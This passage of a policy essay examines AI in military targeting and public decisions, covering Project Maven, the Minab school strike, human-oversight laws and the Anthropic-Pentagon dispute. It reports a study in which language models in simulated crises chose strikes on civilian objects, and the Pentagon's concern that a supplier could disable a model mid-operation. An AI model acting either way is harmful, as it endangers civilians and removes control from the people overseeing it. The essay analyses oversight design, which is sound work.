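Operators had previously used eight or nine systems, often with incompatible data formats, and staff sometimes compared printouts from terminals in different locations. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, recalled that his people spent 97 percent of their time assembling the data and 3 percent analysing it.

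Now a single map combines the sources. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed 179 of them into its version in 2024. Computer-vision models search satellite images and live drone video for possible targets and put a yellow box around each. A person checks the label and can turn the detection into a formal target. The target then appears on a board like those in project-management software, moving from left to right through columns that represent stages of the decision. The software suggests aircraft or other weapons for the strike, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. Depending on their role, the user then sends the target to an officer for approval or sends out the order. The same screen later shows the results.

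Language models, a later addition, let users ask questions in ordinary English, summarise documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Accounts of their importance differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude, as part of Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. But Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* calls Claude an add-on that helps Maven's other parts work together and doesn't directly recommend targets. CSIS cites an anonymous official who believed language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

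Staff therefore no longer carry a detection from one system to the next, assemble the sources themselves, or switch systems between choosing a target, choosing a weapon and ordering the strike. Human approval remains, and Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that people will always make the final decision. Some of the old hand-overs probably only wasted time, but public descriptions of Maven cover systems more than people, so they don't show how many hand-overs had a second person look at the evidence.

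CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The Army exercises it cites support the claim about speed, but CSIS gives no count of errors, and neither does Baker, who takes the opposite view.

### How a school stayed on the target list

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The site had once been part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite pictures from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance. The New York Times (2026) found that the watchtowers near the building were gone, the asphalt had a sports field painted on it, and the walls were now blue and pink.

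The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as a military target when it passed its data to Central Command. The agency's main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late, and Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that updating this entry was probably the job of either the agency or Central Command's own intelligence staff. Someone mapping the workflow should have settled which of the two was responsible.

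An analyst noticed the school and in 2019 recorded the changes in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. A US official gave a similar account in the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), adding that the people who develop targets did not know the building was a school.

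According to The Decoder, The New York Times also reported that the imagery used was seven years old. That was much too old for a strike, but an image from about 2019 should already have shown the fence and the play area. Newer images might not have helped unless someone had compared them with the old ones or had a reason to question the label.

As war approached, Pentagon leaders pressed for more targets. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources described repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), an account of the same report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, adds that analysts were short of time and updated high-priority targets first, such as missile launchers and aircraft. They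 did not reach some entries, including the school's.

It made sense to start by checking the entries for the weapons that most threatened American forces. Buildings don't move, so a strike on one could usually have waited until someone had checked its entry. But the order of strikes seems not to have matched the order of checks, and the missiles hit an unchecked building within the first hours of the war.

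The building was a "deliberate" target, meaning one planned in advance, according to the former military leaders quoted by Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Such targets normally have to get past several more checks:

| Check | Usual practice | What has emerged about Minab | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-strike list | The Pentagon lists protected sites such as schools and hospitals | The office working on updates had stopped after staff cuts | Associated Press |
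| Target vetting | Staff may check the intelligence behind a target, but this step is optional | Central Command reviewed its targets, but it is unclear whether it started this process | The Decoder |
| Final review | Reviewers look at targets again 24 to 48 hours ahead, and can request a computer comparison of old and new images | It is unclear whether anyone requested the comparison | Albergotti |
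| Legal advice and approval | Lawyers review the target, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it | The approving officer's name had not come out by March | The Washington Post |

A lawyer or commander who saw only the military label would have had little reason to object. The first three checks had a better chance of catching the mistake because each could have brought in information from outside the database entry.

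### The death toll and the unpublished findings

Most estimates put the number of dead between 156 and 182. Iranian state media soon reported 168. In April the Minab prosecutor revised this to 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children, and its upper estimate is 168. The Washington Post, citing state media, gave at least 175 in March. CNN and The New Arab later cited state media for a count of 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in all. The 182 figure may come from mistaking the earlier total of 168 for a count of children. Airwars' number is the best supported, since its researchers matched names against many sources.

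A UN fact-finding mission reported on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that it was a war crime, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* refers only to possible war crimes. The mission also concluded that the missile was aimed at the school, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). If so, the missile didn't go astray, which fits the evidence that the building was on the target list, but this doesn't show that anyone involved knew it was a school.

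The US military has said less. Admiral Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, but the United States has not formally accepted responsibility. The Pentagon gave its inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, and Central Command received the findings in April. Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that it was still holding them in July. Sources also told him that Central Command had restricted access to the interviews with those involved, although the interviews might have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes avoid similar mistakes.

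The Pentagon also had not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage, and blamed the later delay on failures that went back years and needed more examination.

By late September the findings were still unpublished. The public doesn't know who approved the target, how many munitions hit the school, or whether Israeli intelligence played any part in choosing it. It is also unclear whether Maven recommended this building or whether the people approving it saw the warning about its age.

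### People, data, staffing or AI

Albergotti's sources blame the thousands of people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at the satellite images could have revealed the school. Software could probably make such a comparison with little effort. But the military was already using Maven to plan the campaign, so having AI available wasn't enough to prevent the mistake.

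CNN's sources also blame people, in their case commanders. If the commanders went ahead knowing that the entries were out of date, the analysts who missed the fence were only partly to blame. Human Rights Watch (2026) stresses that the military had a duty to take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians, whether or not it meant to hit a school.

The most detailed explanation is that the data were wrong. The site was mislabelled in an old database, and the correction never reached it. *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, from The Yeshiva World, reports that Bloomberg's investigation also found that US military databases continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Stale data were not new, since some of the target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. Bad data explain why the building was on the target list, but not why anyone struck it without checking.

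A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of cuts to the staff who work to reduce civilian harm. Wes Bryant, who worked in the office that was updating the no-strike lists, said the lists were already known to be out of date when he was there. The cuts therefore didn't create that problem, though they may have removed a chance to fix it. There were also too few targeting specialists. Shanahan, Project Maven's former head, said he could barely find any as early as 2017.

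There is little evidence that AI picked the school by mistake. The military had already labelled the building as a target, so nobody needed a model to find it. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post he would be surprised if the site wasn't on an older target list.

The other claim is that fast software left people too little time to check. Defense One argues that Maven moved targets along faster than people could validate them. Former officials in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) similarly say that the systems mostly worked as programmed but people may not have been able to keep up. This fits the reports of overloaded analysts. It is hard to know how much of the pressure came from the software, because leaders who want thousands of targets can overload their staff without any AI.

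These explanations are compatible. On the evidence so far, the wrong label made the strike possible, and the last clear opportunity to prevent it was lost when someone decided to bypass the warnings. The unpublished inquiry could change this assessment. For example, if the warning never appeared on the screens the approving officers used, more of the responsibility would lie with whoever connected the systems.

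### Many checks, one error

The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade happened without modern AI. Jon Lindsay, a US Navy intelligence officer during the Kosovo war, studied the bombing in a book that *Kill Chain* draws on. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, had demanded two thousand targets. The CIA nominated only one during the whole war, the procurement office that NATO meant to hit when it bombed the embassy.

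The CIA's analysts had a street address but no coordinates. They tried to work out the location from three outdated maps and chose a building 440 metres from the right one. The Chinese embassy had recently moved into the building they chose. The State Department knew about the move, but the military's database of facilities still listed the embassy at its old location.

Lindsay describes the reviews that followed as circular reporting, because each relied on the last. The growing number of supporting documents "created the illusion of multiple validations", although nobody had gone back to check the location independently. In his journal at the time, Lindsay called it "an immense error, perfectly packaged". On the briefing slide, the target looked as well vetted as hundreds of others that NATO had struck without incident.

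Extra reviewers catch more errors when they check independently. Suppose three reviewers each miss a wrong location one time in five. If their chances of missing it are independent, all three will miss it in 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three rely on the same database and it contains the wrong location, they will miss the error every time, however careful they are. The file will have three signatures either way, so the map of the decision process has to record what each reviewer consulted to show whether the checks were independent.

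The error was a wrong location in Belgrade and a wrong label in Minab, but in both cases somebody in the US government had the right information and it didn't reach the people choosing the target. Another reviewer would have helped only by checking a new source, such as the State Department's records or a current map. Maven's board could have the same weakness as the 1999 slide if it displays a ten-year-old entry the same way as yesterday's sighting.

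### What the military changed afterwards

Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of a Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more publicly available information to the process and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

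The public information is probably the most valuable addition, because it doesn't come from the database that was wrong. But an enemy could list a base as a school on a public map, so a mismatch should prompt a person to look more closely, not remove the target automatically.

Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases. An analyst who finds a wrong entry has to get the responsible agency to change it, or the mistake may come back the next time someone draws up a list. CNN's sources say the old databases already contained warnings, which commanders bypassed. A busy commander could ignore the new flags too, unless someone has to resolve them before a strike can go ahead. The published descriptions of the changes don't make clear whether this is required.

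### Signs that a needed check has gone

Any of these is a reason to go back to the map and find out what an earlier step used to catch:

- Reviewers can't see when someone last checked a record against the real place or person.
- Staff can dismiss a warning without giving a reason, and the case goes ahead anyway.
- Several people approve a case, but all of them rely on the same database or on each other's notes.
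- Staff keep corrections in a notebook, spreadsheet or separate tool that the main system doesn't read.
- Nobody can name the person who has to fix a wrong entry.
- Cases that nobody had time to check go ahead on the same schedule as the rest.
- After new software arrives, staff almost stop sending cases back, although the incoming data are no better.
- The only figures on how well the system works come from the system itself.

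## Deciding which decisions a person must make

A workflow map can easily include dozens of decisions, and no agency has enough trained people to weigh the evidence for every one. If an agency requires human approval for all of them, reviewers will spend most of their attention on choices that hardly matter. The agency has to choose which decisions need a person's deliberate judgment and how to handle the rest.

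Each decision can be made in roughly four ways. A person can decide from the original evidence, using AI only to help find and organise it. A person can approve or reject the software's recommendation. A person can authorise the system in advance and supervise while it acts. Or the software can decide alone, with spot checks afterwards and a way for people to appeal.

### A procedure for sorting decisions

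Five questions help the team choose between these options. The team should answer them separately for each row of the map, because one workflow usually contains very different kinds of decisions.

1. Can anyone undo the decision, and would they learn of the mistake in time? A right of appeal is worth little if the harm comes first.
2. How bad is the worst plausible mistake, both for one person and for everyone the same fault would affect? A wrong debt notice for a few hundred dollars may be a nuisance, but software can send it to hundreds of thousands of people.
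3. Does the decision need legal or moral judgment? Checking that a form has a signature doesn't. Weighing expected civilian deaths against military advantage does, because the two have no common unit.
4. How good are the data on this particular case? This covers their age, what is missing, and whether anything independent confirms them.
5. How long is it before a decision comes too late, and who set that deadline?

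The first three answers show how much a person needs to be involved in the decision. If a mistake would be severe and permanent, or if the decision depends on legal or moral judgment, a person should make it based on the original evidence. If the decision is minor, mechanical and easy to reverse, software can make it. For most decisions in between, a person can approve or reject the software's recommendation.

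The last two answers show whether the person could do the job. If the data are poor, someone has to improve them before anyone decides, because adding another approval won't update an old record. If there is too little time, a commander may be able to authorise the system in advance for a narrow set of conditions. If nobody can make the conditions narrow enough, the organisation shouldn't use the system for that decision.

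Scoring the answers and adding up the points would be a mistake, because a shortage of time could then cancel out the severity of the harm. A decision to launch nuclear weapons would score lower on the need for a human because it must be made within minutes, and few people would accept that as a reason to automate it.

Yes and no answers to the same question may also need different treatment. Wrongly approving a benefit claim costs the agency some money, while wrongly refusing one may leave someone unable to buy food. An agency could let software approve the plainly valid claims and send every possible refusal to a caseworker. However, caseworkers who see only doubtful claims may start to treat all claimants as suspect.

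### A planned strike and an asylum refusal

Here are the answers for one military and one civilian decision, both drawn from workflows that earlier sections described.

| Question | Striking a building on the target list | Refusing an asylum claim |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo it? | No | Partly. An appeal can correct it, but may take most of a year |
| Worst plausible mistake | Killing a building full of civilians | Returning someone to torture or death |
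| Legal or moral judgment | Whether the expected civilian harm is excessive | Whether the claimant is credible and has good reason to fear return |
| Data | The label may be years old, but newer images usually exist | The full transcript exists, but the AI summary may leave things out |
| Time | Usually days, because the building can't move | Weeks or months, with most of the pressure coming from the backlog |

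A person should make both decisions. Whoever decides on the strike needs recent evidence from outside the target database, and the strike should not go ahead until someone has obtained it. The caseworker deciding on the refusal needs to read the transcript, and can use the summary to find passages in it.

Decisions in neighbouring rows of the map need different amounts of human involvement. Keeping a building on the target list is reversible until somebody attacks it, so software could compare new images with old ones and suspend the entry for any building that seemed to have changed. An officer would then decide whether to lift the suspension. In the asylum office, software could schedule interviews by itself and search for country information with light checking. Defending a ship against an incoming missile is as severe a decision as the planned strike but allows only seconds, so a person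 can only authorise it in advance, perhaps limiting it to fast objects on a path towards the ship.

Santoro would object to the third question, because he wants political leaders and military doctrine to settle how much civilian harm is acceptable. The procedure can meet much of this objection if the force sets the limit beforehand and leaves the officer to judge whether the building matches its description on the list, and whether the limit was meant for a case like this one.

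A more practical weakness is that the result depends on who sorts the decisions. An agency short of staff has an incentive to call a mistake reversible, or to describe a decision as only a recommendation. This is one reason to have rules set outside the agency.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires that the people who command or operate a weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The exemptions include one for supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks.

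The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The US government told the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2018 that the term is flexible, and that judgment need not mean manual control of the weapon. People can exercise judgment when they decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander who sends out a weapon to attack any radar in a set area during a set hour could therefore comply without approving any individual strike. The directive sets no minimum for what the commander must know about the area or the weapon's error rate.

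It also excludes anything that isn't a weapon system, so software like Maven seems to fall outside it as long as a person orders the strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would close this gap by treating the software kill chain as a weapon system. That would bring in the systems that shape most targeting decisions today, but officials would then have to say which of dozens of connected programs belong to the weapon. Even the simpler term "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning, as Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

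The 2023 wording may also be replaced. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It also made commanders at every level personally accountable for meeting its obligations on AI, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked how the department would protect troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding, cut testing short or limited commanders' use of their own judgment. The deadline passed in early September, so anyone who relies on the directive should check which version is in force.

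### The Senate committee's bill and nuclear launch

Congress could put the standard into law, where a president couldn't remove it by memorandum. In May and June 2026, five senators introduced bills on military AI, by Just Security's count. The Senate Armed Services Committee then included much of the bills' content in its draft of the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027.

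The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but gives more detail on what it involves. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), human operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene in its operation and stop it. They must have enough monitoring data to do so, and a fail-safe that lets them take manual control. The system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Other provisions cover testing and a store of incident reports.

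These requirements cover equipment, and an inspector could check most of them. The draft is much vaguer about the person operating it. An operator with a stop button and a live data feed may still have only ten seconds to decide and no idea what the data mean. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The committee's draft prohibits the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), which summarises one of the earlier bills, justifies this kind of prohibition on the grounds that some command decisions are so consequential that they should stay with people "regardless of the merits" of letting AI make them. Unlike an argument about reliability, this one would still hold if AI became better than any president at judging whether an attack was real. Presidents Biden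 and Xi had similarly agreed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The ban covers only the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would also have kept AI out of nuclear targeting, but the committee left that provision out. The use of AI in early warning matters at least as much as its use in targeting. A president with ten minutes to respond to a reported attack may have only a software-written assessment to rely on, and a launch would still count as a human decision.

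The House draft called for an updated policy on autonomous systems but included no stronger requirements for human oversight, according to *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* by ARI, an advocacy group that supports such requirements. Neither the human-judgment rules nor the nuclear-launch ban had become law by early December 2026. A later text of the bill with a joint explanatory statement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and still had to pass. Until Congress legislates, the standard comes mainly from the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

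### Rules for American civilian agencies

The central document for civilian agencies is M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It focuses on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Its list of uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact includes decisions about access to federal benefits.

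An agency with a high-impact AI system must test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply. They must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet these requirements, unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

This resembles the first two questions of the sorting procedure, since it directs effort to the decisions that could do the most harm. But "principal basis" is open to argument. If a claims processor at the Department of Veterans Affairs reads an AI summary and then a few original documents, an official could say the documents were the basis. The memorandum also requires oversight suited to the use but doesn't specify how much time or evidence the overseer needs. It doesn't apply to national security systems, for which NSPM-11 ordered a separate governance policy.

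### The European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It also explicitly requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national law can relax this for policing and asylum.

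High-risk uses under the EU AI Act include deciding who gets public benefits and helping officials examine asylum claims. But a system for one of these uses can be exempt from the high-risk requirements if it only performs a preparatory task and doesn't profile people. An asylum authority might argue that a tool for summarising interviews is preparatory. The wording allows that argument, but I think exempting the tool would be a bad result, because an omission in the summary can decide the case. Article 14, which covers human oversight, also sets no minimum review time and doesn't specify what share of errors reviewers must catch.

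It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and asylum, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws.

The act does not cover a targeting system, because it excludes AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies it. If a police force later adopts a system built for an army, the act applies to that use.

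Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. If "solely" covered only cases where no human was involved, an agency could avoid the rule by having someone click "approve".

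The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that it only produced scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. A government agency whose caseworkers nearly always follow a score may therefore be making automated decisions legally, even though a person signs each one. National courts have to work out how strong the reliance must be.

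### The United Kingdom

Britain has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Parliament didn't define "meaningful", but ministers can specify by regulation what does and doesn't count.

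The same act makes automated decisions easier to justify. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions if they tell the person concerned and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as a person's religion, politics or sexual orientation. Asylum files contain a lot of this data.

The test of meaningful human involvement works better for AI risk scores than for AI summaries. If a caseworker adopts a risk score without thinking, a court could find that the human involvement wasn't meaningful. But a caseworker who thinks hard about a summary that omits the claimant's account of torture will seem to meet the test and still make the wrong decision. The law protects people from decisions made without a human, but does little to regulate what information that human sees.

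Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon system that identifies, selects and attacks targets. This can be live supervision or limits that someone sets beforehand, so "context-appropriate" is about as flexible as "appropriate". A 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI also covers decision support, and makes senior officers responsible for the risks in their part of the organisation. The Cove, a professional development site of the Australian Army, lists three different policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same law of war. Officers in a joint operation could therefore be working to different standards for the same target.

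Britain is meanwhile building a network to pass target data between its sensors and weapons much faster. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) raises concerns about human control in these plans and about the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. Without those records, the ministry has no good way of finding out whether human involvement in its strikes was enough.

### The United Nations talks

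No treaty specifically governs autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023 its members told a group of experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference, scheduled for November 2026. The group's working draft would prohibit weapons that can't be used lawfully and regulate the rest, requiring context-appropriate human judgment and control.

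The convention works by consensus, so a single military power can block a binding text. Support is broader at the General Assembly, where 166 countries voted for a resolution on these weapons in December 2024 and three voted against. A treaty negotiated there wouldn't need everyone's consent, but the states with the most advanced weapons could decline to join. Either way, the talks focus on weapons that select and attack targets, so an officer who approves a list compiled by software is outside their main subject, much as under the American directive.

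### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Because so much is undefined, a supplier's contract can contain the most specific limits. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon, signed in July 2025, prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the later court opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk. The department then ordered its removal within 180 days, which is why Maven has been losing the model.

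Anthropic's main concern about weapons was reliability. Amodei said the best current models weren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, but he left open the possibility that later ones would be. On surveillance, he argued that AI can combine scattered data, much of it legal to buy, into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up.

The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in illegal surveillance or in weapons without human involvement. It objected to a private company choosing which lawful operations the military could carry out. In court, it added that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation if the company believed the military had crossed one of its limits. Anthropic answered that it could not switch off or change a model once it was running on the military's classified systems.

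The limits would have made little difference to the Pentagon if it wanted neither use. But "all lawful uses" covers more than the Pentagon's reassurances did. Directive 3000.09 allows some weapons to select and attack targets without further approval, so using Claude in one could be lawful and still break Anthropic's terms. The underlying disagreement was about who could rule out lawful uses.

Other suppliers accepted versions of the Pentagon's formula. OpenAI announced an agreement within days of the deadline. The published parts allow all lawful purposes, but bar its system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. The company later added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. Because the weapons limit depends on government policy, it would normally loosen whenever the policy did, though OpenAI said its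 contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing. xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" term. According to press reports in April, Google's agreement has a sentence against using its models for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives the company no veto over lawful operations.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful in August. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude's continued use as the kind of national security risk the statute covers.

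Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the D.C. Circuit's judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. CCIA, the technology industry's association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates more uncertainty for everyone who sells to the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had apparently not decided on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s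 Case Next?*, predicted from three earlier cases that it would probably rehear the case.

The courts are deciding whether the government may exclude a supplier in this way, not whether Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon or whether Anthropic's limits were wise.

### Who should draw the line?

A supplier knows its model's weaknesses better than its customers do. If its own tests show that a model often confuses ambulances with military lorries, it would be irresponsible to sell that model for choosing targets without warning the customer. A supplier can also act long before a legislature does, and it is normally free to decide what it sells.

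But nobody elected the supplier, and it usually can't see the operation its model is part of. Its limits also bind only its own product. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon turned to competitors with looser terms, so the practical effect on autonomous weapons may be small. The Pentagon's fear of a model that stops working in mid-operation is reasonable in principle, whether or not it was justified in Anthropic's case. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* describes how NSPM-11 addresses this fear with contract clauses that bar suppliers from disabling or degrading a system without approval. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. A supplier that expects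 to lose its contract may not disclose a weakness that it should.

The commander knows the circumstances best, and the memorandum places accountability for AI within the chain of command. Someone at that level has to judge whether a general rule fits the case. But leaving the whole decision to commanders is unwise, because they are under the most pressure to act quickly and few of them could assess a model's error rate themselves. Before the Minab strike, senior commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence for the sake of speed.

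A legislature can bind every supplier and commander, and voters can remove its members. But it tends to make rules slowly, and those rules tend to be general and often have exceptions. In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict argues that Congress should have to vote to allow any AI system that could kill civilians with almost no human intervention. He prefers this to waivers that a president can grant alone. The analyst Michael Klare thinks the exceptions in two of the military AI bills are strict, but concedes that a determined Pentagon will always find a way around Congress.

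The sorting procedure suggests how to divide the work. A legislature should settle whether a machine should ever decide to launch a nuclear weapon or refuse someone asylum, because these are moral questions on which soldiers and engineers have no special authority. The quality of a model is largely a technical matter, so suppliers should have to disclose what they know about it before signing a contract. They should be free to refuse a use at that point without punishment, but not to withdraw the model during an operation. Commanders and agency heads would then apply the rules to their own circumstances, and could require a person to make more decisions than the law does, but not fewer.

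## Designing what the reviewer sees and when

A rule that a person must make a decision usually lets whoever builds the software decide what that person sees on screen. The design choices include how much of the work the AI does, whether its output appears before or after the reviewer has formed a view, what information comes with the output, and what the reviewer must do before the case moves on. Many of the safer options take longer, so an agency needs some idea of the benefit of the extra time.

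### From flagged evidence to a drafted decision

At its most limited, software only flags evidence, such as passages in an interview transcript or vehicles in a drone video. This saves the least time, because the reviewer still has to interpret and weigh all the evidence. A wrong flag is fairly easy to catch, since the reviewer is already looking at the passage or vehicle. Missing flags are a bigger problem, because a reviewer who gets used to reading the highlighted passages may stop reading the others.

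A ranked list shows reviewers which cases to open first. It saves time across a whole caseload, but a serious case that the software wrongly ranks at the bottom may wait a long time for review.

In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred looking for points the AI had wrongly awarded, using what they knew of its weaknesses, or concentrating on borderline answers. The workshops explored what people wanted from a grade-checking screen, so they don't show that selective checking catches more wrong grades.

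A single recommendation is quicker to deal with, because the reviewer only has to accept or reject it, but the danger is that nobody considers alternatives. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 wargame at the US Army War College in which a team of staff officers had access to Donovan, a planning tool that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the organisers allowed it. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team realised this half an hour into play, yet one member still said, "The machine said it was okay." The team changed the plan so late that it nearly lost the game. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and a team without Donovan might also have made a bad plan.

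A reviewer who sees several options can compare them. In the US Air Force's DASH trials, software proposed courses of action to the officers who manage air battles. After one trial in 2025, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said the software had produced more options much faster than people did, but that they weren't necessarily all viable. In a later trial, the Air Force reported that 97 percent of the best software's options were viable and tactically valid. People working without the software took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met that standard.

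That is a good reason to let software propose options. But the comparison covers only the quality of the options, and an officer still has to notice the bad ones. If 97 in 100 are sound, the officer will see a bad one only about once in 33 options, and may well have stopped looking by then. Long lists also take time to read.

The options may also share a fault. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three language models in 90 simulated international crises with no human staff. All three selected strikes on civilian objects. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. Newer models may behave quite differently, but a gap this wide suggests that an army's choice of model affects what kinds of options its officers will see.

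Having software draft the decision can save the most time, since the draft includes the writing. But the reviewer then gets the conclusion and the reasons together, in finished prose, and may correct the wording instead of weighing the evidence. Drafting is safer after the reviewer has decided, because the software then only writes up reasons that a person has already given.

### Judging before seeing the output

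People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. One way to prevent this is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's output.

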